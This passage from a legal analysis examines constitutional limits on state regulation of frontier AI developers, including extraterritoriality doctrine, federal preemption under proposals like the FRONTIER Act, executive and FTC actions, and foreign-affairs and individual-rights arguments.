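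The court refused to rehear the case in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The two sides then agreed to a final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). The winning trade group said in Association for Accessible Medicines' *A Minnesota law was found by the district court and appeals court* (2025) that every court to face the question had agreed with it. But in February 2026 a challenge to Illinois's drug-price law was still before another appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026), calling the law an unconstitutional extraterritorial regulation.

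States have fared better in cases about laws that do not control prices. Before *Pork Producers*, the Ninth Circuit rejected an extraterritoriality challenge to California's foie gras law, and the Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, rejected one to a Colorado statute. Both courts stressed that the laws did not fix prices or link them to prices in other states. These rulings do not directly contradict the drug cases, but they are a better guide to the frontier laws, which do not regulate what developers charge.

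The drug cases could still matter for AI because developers also sell through intermediaries. A developer in San Francisco may sell access to its model to a software company in Denver, whose app has a user in Minneapolis. The Eighth Circuit's ruling would apply almost directly if Minnesota capped the price the Denver company pays the developer. But if Minnesota required the developer to publish a safety framework, the developer would have to persuade a court to extend a rule about price regulation to safety regulation.

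### From websites to trained models

In the 1990s some judges thought the internet made state regulation unworkable. New York had made it a crime to send minors harmful sexual material over the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge, Loretta Preska, blocked the law. She reasoned that people who posted pictures online could not tell where their viewers were or keep New Yorkers out. A Californian who posted something legal in California would have to obey New York's law even when the viewers were in Oregon, and other states could add conflicting rules. Preska concluded that the internet, like the railways, needed national regulation.

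Goldsmith and Volokh reply to this view in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Geographical Information and the Dormant Commerce Clause*. They argue that courts should stop assuming that an online company has more trouble than a shop in following different state laws, because major internet companies already use geolocation, which estimates where a user is, to change what people see. They think a judge should look at how the company uses location data for its own business. They would not let a company escape a law just because geolocation makes mistakes, especially if the law excuses reasonable efforts to comply. They accept that the cost could be too high for some small companies.

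They also argue that a company cannot defeat a state law by saying it prefers one national system. Kentucky applied its consumer protection law to people selling through Amazon. Amazon made them charge the same price in every state, so they complained that Kentucky was in effect setting their prices nationwide. An appeals court upheld the law in 2021 because this effect depended on how Amazon had chosen to organise its marketplace.

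The argument works well for a chatbot's output, because a developer can add a filter or a warning for people in Illinois without changing the service in Ohio. It works less well for training. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that developers cannot train a model to suit each state, because training takes months and cannot be divided into separate parts.

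Frazier is right about only some rules. If a state required developers to exclude certain virology papers from training data, a company might have to train a second model from scratch. If the state instead required the model to refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous, the company could fine-tune a separate version for that state or filter the answers. Rules on protecting the shared weights are the hardest to confine to one state.

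Amazon could have let its sellers charge different prices by changing its policy and software, whereas a developer might have to repeat months of expensive work. A judge should not treat these as the same kind of business choice. But the developer can instead use geolocation to stop serving the state. *Pork Producers* suggests that this option may be enough to defeat an extraterritoriality claim, even if leaving would be costly. Open-weight publishers cannot leave a state this way, so they have a stronger claim.

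### Three duties a state might impose

The simplest case is a law governing models offered to the state's residents. Suppose Illinois required every chatbot available there to refuse to help people make biological weapons. The law would probably survive an extraterritoriality challenge even if the developer trained the model in California and ran it in Virginia, because the service would reach people in Illinois. Even Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, says states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell within the state. The result would be different if Illinois made developers promise to charge Illinois subscribers no more than Ohio subscribers, since that would resemble the promise in *Healy*.

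Whether a state may impose a duty on training done elsewhere depends more on how the duty is worded. Illinois could forbid a company to offer residents a model unless the company had tested it for dangerous abilities during training. That would resemble Proposition 12, because the duty would apply only to a product the company had chosen to offer in the state. If Illinois instead ordered every company with customers there to test every model it trains, including one used only by the company's researchers in Texas, it would be regulating work in Texas on a product that never entered Illinois. Arnold & Porter warn that a company's having some business or employees in a state may not justify such a rule if the work has little effect there. They compare it to California's requirement that royalties be paid on resales of art even in other states, which the Ninth Circuit struck down in 2015.

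New York's RAISE Act is closer to the safer version because it covers only models with some link to the state. California's SB 53 has no such limit, so it is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. If California enforced SB 53 against a Texas laboratory over a model that it used only internally, the laboratory would have a serious objection. A court could avoid the constitutional question by presuming that the legislature did not mean to regulate such out-of-state activity.

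Frazier also objects to the lawmakers' motives, treating the RAISE Act sponsor's statement that it would help keep people safe throughout the country and the world as a tacit admission that New York was legislating for outsiders. But a law that protects New Yorkers does not become invalid because it also protects people in Ohio. California voters could act out of concern for pigs in other states as long as their law applied to pork sold in California. A model's connection to New York matters more than the sponsor's motives in deciding whether the state may regulate it.

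State regulation of AI development is hardest to defend when the developer has no customers in the state. Suppose a Texas company trains a powerful model, keeps it for its own use and has no staff, property or users in Illinois. Illinois lawmakers fear that someone could steal the model and use it to attack a hospital in Chicago, so they require the company to have its security audited. Their fear may be reasonable, but by the same reasoning every state could regulate every powerful model in the country.

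Illinois could reply that states may sometimes punish acts committed elsewhere. If someone in Indiana shoots a person across the state line in Illinois, Illinois can prosecute, because the shooter meant to cause harm there and did. But the Texas company has not harmed anyone and does not intend to. Arnold & Porter conclude that courts have not settled how far a state can regulate conduct elsewhere based on that conduct's effects within the state. A duty based only on a possible future effect seems likely to fail. Illinois might also struggle to bring the company before its courts. In 2023 the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania require companies to consent to lawsuits there as a condition of doing business in the state, but a company that does no business in Illinois has not accepted such a condition.

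Illinois would be in a stronger legal position after an attack, when someone injured in Chicago could claim that the company's careless security had contributed to the harm. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* explains that the Due Process Clause stops states from imposing punitive damages for conduct that was lawful where it took place, but limits ordinary liability much less. A state may therefore have more power to compensate victims than to prevent an attack, although prevention is the main purpose of the frontier laws.

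### How should courts draw the line?

*Bounded Extraterritoriality*, another law review article, argues that courts have confused three problems. The first is a law that regulates people or activities with no real connection to the state, such as the Texas company without customers. The second is a law so broad that it takes over decisions that belong to other states. The third is a law that burdens commerce too heavily, which is a matter for the balancing test. The article uses "extraterritoriality" only for the second kind.

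The article adapts a test from state tax cases, called internal consistency, to identify state laws that reach too far. A court imagines that every state has claimed authority on the same ground as the state whose law is being challenged. If two or more states would then inevitably regulate the same activity, the court presumes that the state has gone too far. A rule that governs chatbot answers based on the user's location would pass, because each user is in one state at a time. A training rule that applies to any company serving the state's residents would fail, because every state where the company had customers could regulate the same training run.

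The test is easy to apply and does not penalise large states for their size. But it counts overlaps even when they do little harm. If fifty states required a company to publish the same safety framework, the company could satisfy them all with one document, yet a judge applying the test would presume all fifty laws invalid. The test would be more useful if a state could rebut the presumption by showing that a developer could easily comply with every law at once.

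*The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* predicts that courts will rely on *Pike* balancing instead, because it is the only proposed limit they have applied to this kind of law. Balancing would let a judge distinguish a shared document from fifty conflicting ways of training a model. But it is also less predictable, and after *Pork Producers* the justices disagree about when judges may use it.

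A stricter theory starts from popular sovereignty, the idea that each state's people govern themselves and have no right to govern their neighbours. On this view, a state can abuse its power even through a law that formally applies only to local business. For example, California might require every company operating there to pay its Texas workers California's minimum wage. The theory explains why this requirement seems wrong even though a company could avoid it by leaving California. But under the same theory, a training rule that applied only to models offered in the state could also be invalid, and a judge would find that result hard to reconcile with *Pork Producers*.

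| Duty | Internal consistency | *Pike* balancing | Popular sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in chatbots offered to residents | Valid | Usually valid | Probably valid |
| Training standards for models offered to residents | Presumed invalid | Depends on cost and benefit | Doubtful |
| Security audits of a firm with no local customers | Presumed invalid | Doubtful, since the firm cannot escape by leaving the market | Invalid |

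All three theories allow a state to regulate the service its residents receive and cast doubt on audits of a firm with no local customers. They differ most over training, where the frontier laws have most of their out-of-state effects. *Pork Producers* favours the states on this point for now, provided they tie their rules to models available within their borders.

### Climate lawsuits and *Suncor*

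The Supreme Court could say more about this in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil for damage from climate change, alleging that the companies misled the public about fossil fuels and so contributed to harm in Colorado. The companies reply that Boulder is using Colorado law to penalise emissions all over the world. The Colorado Supreme Court let the claims proceed in May 2025. Maryland's highest court dismissed similar claims in 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court*.

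The companies argue that the Constitution bars states from regulating beyond their borders and makes the states equal sovereigns, so no single state's law can govern pollution that crosses state lines. This argument bears directly on AI. The National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor* also describes their other arguments, which concern foreign affairs and the federal Clean Air Act. Boulder says it wants compensation for local injuries and is not trying to control anyone's emissions.

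The justices heard the case on October 5, 2026. Several of them doubted whether the Colorado decision was final enough for them to review, according to The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, found the outcome hard to predict. *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) reports that the case was still undecided on November 20. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* predicts a decision before July 2027.

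If the Court dismisses the case because it came too early, the decision will have no bearing on AI. A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would have little, since Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier models. A ruling that the Constitution itself bars Boulder's claims would matter much more, because AI developers could cite it against victims who sued under their own state's law. A victory for Boulder would help those victims, but it would not establish that a state can order audits before anyone is hurt.

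The companies and the federal government also rely on older pollution cases, which they say limit a state's power to apply its own law when pollution from another state causes harm within its borders. The leading case interpreted the Clean Water Act, so it does not automatically extend to AI. If the Court made such a limit a constitutional rule, California could still regulate the laboratories in California, but Illinois might be unable to apply its law to them when their models injured people in Chicago. Much of the power over frontier developers would then belong to the states with the most to lose economically from using it.

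## When can the federal government displace state AI laws?

Congress can end many disputes over state AI laws by passing a statute that overrides them. A developer challenging Illinois's yearly audit requirement would then only have to show that a valid federal law displaces it, rather than prove that it burdens interstate commerce or regulates work in Texas. Congress has not passed such a law, so the Trump administration has looked for the power to override state laws in older statutes and in the president's own authority.

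### How federal law could displace Illinois's audits

Congress displaces state law most clearly when it says so in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. If a federal act barred states from requiring audits of frontier developers, it would override Illinois's audit requirement, and judges would only have to decide what counts as an audit.

Courts can also infer preemption when a statute does not mention it. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that states cannot regulate it at all, even with rules that match federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress had taken over the registration of non-citizens, so Arizona could not make it a state crime to break the federal registration rules. If Congress created a federal licence for frontier developers, with its own inspectors and technical standards, a developer could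 argue that Illinois's audits were preempted even if they duplicated federal ones. A federal duty to publish a safety framework would hardly support that argument.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law. This would happen if Illinois required developers to show their security controls to auditors who had no federal clearance, and federal law forbade showing those controls to anyone without one. Conflict preemption also applies when a state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so an injured driver could not sue Honda under local law for leaving out an airbag. If Congress deliberately let developers choose between a private audit and government testing, Illinois could not insist on the audit.

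Arguments that a state law obstructs Congress's goals give judges a lot of freedom, because judges must first decide what those goals were. The Supreme Court has become warier of such arguments. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it said that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officers.

Since 1947, courts have often presumed that Congress did not mean to displace a state's police power unless that purpose was "clear and manifest." This presumption should help Illinois, because preventing deaths and injuries is a traditional use of the police power. But in 2016 the Supreme Court said that the presumption does not apply when a statute has an express preemption clause, and that judges should then focus on the clause's wording. The presumption is therefore most useful to a state when the federal statute does not mention preemption.

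Congress also chooses whether its rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose it required an audit every two years. Illinois could keep its yearly audits if the rule were a floor, just as states can set a minimum wage above the federal one, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress could even forbid state audits without requiring any federal ones, though that would raise a separate constitutional problem.

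### Can Congress block state rules without making its own?

Congress can regulate companies, but it cannot give orders to state governments. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers. Under the same rule, Congress could not make Illinois's attorney general enforce a federal audit law.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied this rule to a federal prohibition on states, a 1992 act that barred most of them from authorising sports betting. New Jersey authorised it anyway, and the sports leagues sued, arguing that the act was ordinary preemption. Justice Samuel Alito replied that a preemption law must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress and must regulate private people or companies, by giving them either federal duties or federal rights. The ban gave them neither, so the Court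 struck it down as an order to state legislatures.

Alito contrasted it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which bars states from enforcing laws on airlines' prices, routes and services. Although that act also looks like an order to the states, Alito read it as giving airlines a federal right to set these themselves, subject only to certain federal limits.

A bare moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal standard, falls between these examples. A state could argue that Congress was telling legislatures not to act without regulating anyone itself, as in *Murphy*. Developers could answer that the moratorium gave them a federal right to build and sell models free from state regulation, as the airline act did for airlines. The developers' argument seems better, because a moratorium would protect private companies from restrictions, whereas the betting law stopped a state from lifting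 a restriction on private people. In 1998, Congress similarly barred states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax in its place.

The comparison with airlines is imperfect, however, because airlines remained subject to federal safety rules. Courts have not settled whether Congress can give a company a right to be free of state safety rules when there are no federal ones. Congress would be safer wording a law to say that a developer may offer its model without a state audit than to say that no state may pass an audit law. It would have the most trouble defending a law barring states from regulating their own use of AI, because that law would give no private person a right.

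### Paying states to drop their rules

Congress can also pay states to adopt policies that it could not order them to adopt. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such spending must serve the general welfare, and the terms must be clear to states before they accept the money. The condition must relate to the purpose of the funding, and it cannot require states to violate the Constitution or leave them no real choice. The drinking-age condition met these requirements because it related to safe highways and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

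In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that Congress had coerced states by leaving them no real choice. Congress had told states to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of an average state's budget.

If Congress created a modest AI fund and offered it only to states without audit laws, Illinois could refuse the money and keep its audits. If Congress instead threatened to withhold Illinois's entire Medicaid grant, the condition would be struck down under *NFIB*. A condition on broadband grants would probably not be coercive, because the grants are a small part of a state's spending. It would be more vulnerable to the objection that it is unrelated to the grants' purpose, since auditing a model has much less to do with building broadband networks than a drinking age has to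 do with road safety.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress nearly tested both theories in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, with no federal safety standard to replace it. Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money, partly because Senate rules require each part of such a bill to affect the budget. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so no court had to decide whether either version was constitutional.

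The White House tried again on March 20, 2026, with a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The framework is a recommendation, so it does not displace any state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called it light on protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

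The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). Illinois could probably keep its audits under such a clause, unless a developer showed that it could not obey both laws or that the audits obstructed the federal scheme.

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI systems but let states regulate how people use those systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every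 six months. Both the audits and the broadest limits on states would have expired after the three years unless Congress renewed them.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave them in force. DLA Piper's view is more convincing, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the preemption clause as focused on state laws that specifically regulate model development. The duties in SB 53 and its two successors fit that description.

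Critics attacked the draft for different reasons. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that it replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the federal protections were too weak. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

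Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The main proposals differ in what states would lose and in what the federal government would require instead.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Federal duties on frontier developers | Duration of the limit on states |
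|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI regulation | None | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on AI development | Safety frameworks and audits every six months | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, licensed verifiers for the largest developers, emergency orders | No end date |
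| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal act | Wider incident reporting and new rules on AI that helps build AI | Full text not released |

### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states and cities from adopting or enforcing any rule on catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers." Although the section addresses the states, it probably satisfies *Murphy*, because the rest of the bill regulates private developers. The bill also avoids the problem in *Printz*, because state attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties only if they opted in.

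The hardest word to interpret is "new". It could mean duties that states add after the act passes, in which case California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their existing laws. Or it could mean any duty that goes beyond federal law, whenever the state adopted it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office supports the broader reading, because it says the clause is aimed at those three states' laws. But Congress votes on the text, not the summary, and the text does not name the laws. Even under the narrower reading, Illinois's audit duty would be hard to classify, because the legislature created it in 2026 but it does not start until 2028. If Congress passed the act in 2027, whether the duty was new would depend on which of those dates counts.

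Congress could fix this by adding a date. California did so in SB 53's clause on local rules.

A state might also try to keep a rule in force by copying the federal one. The federal statute in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) barred state requirements for medical devices that differed from or added to federal ones, but the Supreme Court still let patients sue under state law for breaches of matching duties. California could similarly argue that a framework duty identical to the federal one is not "new". But winning would gain it little, because an attorney general who opted in could already enforce the federal duty, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

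The bill could leave some companies with less regulation than they have now. It would require a safety framework only from frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company that has trained a frontier model and earns $600 million a year, but has spent only $800 million on AI in those three years, must publish a safety framework under the state laws but would not have to under the federal bill. If section 9(b) displaced the state laws, no government in the United States could require that document, though the company would still have to publish a federal transparency report on each new model. The Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could grow.

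Conversely, a start-up that has earned $100 million and spent $2 billion over three years falls below the states' revenue threshold but would need a framework under the federal bill.

Section 9(b) also covers disclosure, audits and reports, but not the strictest kinds of rule, such as technical security standards or limits on training. Read literally, it would stop Illinois from requiring an audit but not from banning models trained with more than 10^27 operations. A developer could still argue that such a ban obstructs the federal scheme, since *Geier* allows that argument even when a statute has its own preemption clause. Section 8 lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, or for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A state ban imposed without such a finding would undermine those limits. But section 8 makes its procedure exclusive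 only for federal officials, including the president, so a state could reply that Congress chose not to bind the states.

### What the savings clauses would protect

Section 9(c) would preserve four kinds of state law, including laws of general application that do not target AI developers. If someone used a model to attack a Chicago hospital, for example, the victims could still sue the developer for negligence under Illinois law, as they could sue any other company.

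States could also regulate the use and deployment of AI, including through privacy and civil rights laws, as long as they put no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release." This line is hard to draw for a company such as OpenAI, which both builds models and runs chatbots on them. The bill's definition of a developer excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer." If Illinois required chatbots to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, it would say that it was regulating a service. OpenAI could answer that the rule regulated development because complying required retraining the model. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers.

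The remaining clauses preserve laws that protect children from harm when they use AI, and rules on what state governments buy and use. Under the purchasing clause, California could refuse to buy a model for its agencies unless the developer had passed an independent audit. The state could no longer require that audit by law, but a developer would have a commercial reason to accept it, though only if government contracts were worth more to it than the cost of the audit.

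### Trahan's floor and the next Congress

On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would displace state laws that are less protective than it is, but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reports that she has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

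A federal floor would preserve Illinois's audits only if they were more protective than the federal ones, which could be difficult to judge. Illinois's audits check compliance. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would also require the largest developers to undergo a more demanding review, in which a licensed verifier judges whether their precautions are adequate. Illinois's law might still be more protective for a company too small to need a verifier. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as wholes, duty by duty or company by company. If Congress gave that decision to a federal agency, developers would get an answer sooner, but states would have less control over whether their laws stayed in force.

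Under a federal floor, the industry would also lose much of what it wants from preemption, because a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Keith reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told a panel on December 1 that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption. If Congress did, a floor would produce something close to a single national rule until a state passed a stricter one. CCIA's Matt Schruers said on the same panel that the industry wanted a consistent standard, not preemption for its own sake.

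Trahan's party, the Democrats, gained control of Congress in the November elections and, according to Lau and colleagues, will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate from January. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Trahan will need Republican support to enact a floor. H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors must reintroduce it.

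In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, says that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, which makes further state laws more likely.

### What the president can do without Congress

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is unlawful for some other reason. The order also threatened states' access to some broadband funding and asked federal agencies to develop their own preemption claims.

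Butler objected that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and an executive order indeed cannot repeal SB 53. But the task force does not need that power, because the Justice Department can sue a state and ask a judge to apply the Constitution or a federal statute. The department still needs a convincing legal argument, and the order provides none that a developer could not already make. The department sued over Colorado's AI Act alongside Elon Musk's company xAI, but Colorado rewrote the act in May 2026 before any court ruled.

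The broadband money comes from the $42.5 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021. To the extent that federal law allows, the order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the programme's non-deployment funds, which pay for purposes other than building networks. Federal law may not allow this. Under *Dole*, a condition must be clear to states when they accept the money, and the 2021 statute set no condition about AI laws. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. A state could make the same argument about its AI laws and would have a good chance of winning.

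Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order. Attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia separately objected to federal preemption efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The commission would first have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not preempt state rules on internet service where it lacked authority to regulate. Congress wrote the commission's main statute for telephone and broadcasting companies, so the commission would have great difficulty using it to justify a rule about how AI developers manage catastrophic risk.

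The administration has had more success with persuasion. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which it called "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. The letter had no legal force, and legislators may have had other reasons for letting the bill die, but the episode suggests that a president can use party loyalty to influence state law where he has no power to preempt it. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

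### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The Federal Trade Commission's theory is the most inventive part of the administration's plan. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the executive order told the agency to explain how existing law displaces state rules that make developers alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. The commission voted 2–0 in July 2026 to publish a proposal.

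Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Users generally expect an AI system to be accurate, so a company that secretly steers its answers towards some other goal may be deceiving them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that this could include steering to comply with a state law. The FTC (2026) concludes that federal law would displace such a state law where the two conflict.

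It gives Colorado's AI Act as an example. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will repay their loans, and the developer adjusts the predictions because the state forbids discriminatory results. In the FTC's view, the developer has misled a bank that expected the most accurate predictions. Colorado could respond that a model trained on biased lending records may not have been accurate before the adjustment.

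A more basic weakness of the theory is that a developer could obey both laws. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) explains that a company can avoid deception by clearly and repeatedly disclosing that its system puts other objectives first. The developer could therefore adjust its model as Colorado required and tell the bank that it had done so. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs a federal goal of accurate AI, but Section 5 bans deception, which disclosure prevents.

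A policy statement also carries little legal weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court did not defer to a federal drug regulator's claim, made in the introduction to a rule, that its labeling decisions displaced state lawsuits. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) opposed the FTC proposal, and Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC as saying that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law." That claim is slightly too broad, because a valid federal regulation can override a conflicting state law, but it is a fair criticism of the proposed policy statement, which would only describe how the FTC reads a statute.

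The digital rights group EFF (2026) agrees that the proposal exceeds the agency's power under Section 5. It adds that the vague wording could let officials pressure developers informally, and that having the government decide which answers are accurate enough raises a free-speech problem. EFF thinks the disclosures that would let companies obey both laws would make that problem worse.

The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would have little effect on the laws on frontier developers, because a company can comply with them without changing any of its model's answers.

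### National security and talks with China

The federal government could also argue that state AI laws interfere with foreign policy. Courts have struck down state laws on this ground in cases where the amount of federal action varied widely.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) required the least federal action to displace a state law. Oregon limited inheritances by people in foreign countries, and its judges used the law to examine how communist governments treated property. A 1923 treaty with Germany protected the right of the East German heirs in the case to inherit the estate's land, but no treaty or statute displaced the Oregon law for the rest of the property. The Justice Department had not claimed that the law was harming foreign relations. The Supreme Court still struck it down because the state was intruding on foreign affairs.

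In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, and Congress then passed a statute giving the president flexible power over sanctions. The Court held that the state's rigid penalties weakened the president's bargaining position.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the closest comparison to the frontier laws because it also concerned a duty to disclose. California made insurers publish details of policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The president had signed agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlements. By five votes to four, the Court held that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy, although the agreements did not expressly preempt it.

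Suppose the president is negotiating limits on advanced AI with China and announces that Illinois's audits weaken his position. *Garamendi* would not help him much, because the president in that case had already signed agreements. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court also refused to let President George W. Bush use a memorandum to make Texas follow an international court's ruling, although a treaty required the United States to comply with it. The Court described the *Garamendi* cases as covering the settlement of claims with foreign governments, which Congress had accepted for many years, and there is no such history for audits of American companies.

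The president could instead rely on *Zschernig*, which does not require an agreement. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, used it in 2012 to strike down a California law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide. The court thought the state had no serious claim to be regulating a traditional state subject. Illinois has a much better claim, because it requires audits to protect people from death and injury and applies the same rule to American and Chinese developers. A state law that banned only Chinese models from private use, or made developers report on China's government, would be far easier to challenge.

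National security could still limit some state demands without a new statute. If an Illinois auditor asked to see classified work that a developer had done for the Pentagon, existing secrecy laws would forbid the company from showing it, and ordinary conflict preemption would excuse the refusal. California's SB 53 avoids most such conflicts because it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law.

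A signed agreement with China would put the president in a stronger position, especially if it set rules for the same incidents that states require developers to report. If the two governments promised to keep certain reports confidential, a state would have difficulty justifying their publication. But a court might still enforce the rest of the state's law. After *Medellín*, the president would be safer asking Congress to turn the agreement into a statute.

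## Do constitutional rights bind states more tightly than the federal government?

A developer can also claim that a state AI law violates its individual rights, such as freedom of speech. These claims are usually just as strong against a federal law, although the Supreme Court recognises a few exceptions and has abandoned others.

### How the Bill of Rights came to bind the states

The Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments, originally limited only the federal government. In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), the Supreme Court held that a wharf owner could not use the Fifth Amendment to demand compensation from the city after its street works filled the water around his wharf with silt. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment barred states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Court gradually read this clause to include most of the Bill of Rights,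 a process called incorporation. It has treated the right to free speech as binding on the states since 1925.

In *McDonald v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected the view, held by some justices for decades, that a right could be weaker against a state than against Congress. The case concerned a city law that in effect banned handguns. Chicago wanted to be free to choose its own response to gun violence. Justice Samuel Alito replied that an incorporated right has the same content at every level of government, even though this always limits local experiments.

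*Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) removed the best-known exception by holding that the Sixth Amendment requires juries to be unanimous to convict in both state and federal courts. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two, which would not have been enough in federal court. The state relied on a 1972 case in which eight justices thought the same rule should apply in state and federal courts, but split evenly on whether it should require unanimity. The ninth, Lewis Powell, thought that only federal juries had to be unanimous, and his vote decided the case.

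A few rights still bind only the federal government, including the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not fine a hedge fund manager for fraud in its own tribunal, because he was entitled to a jury. A federal agency that fined an AI developer in its own tribunal might face the same objection. A state agency would not face it under the Seventh Amendment, although the state's own constitution might require a jury.

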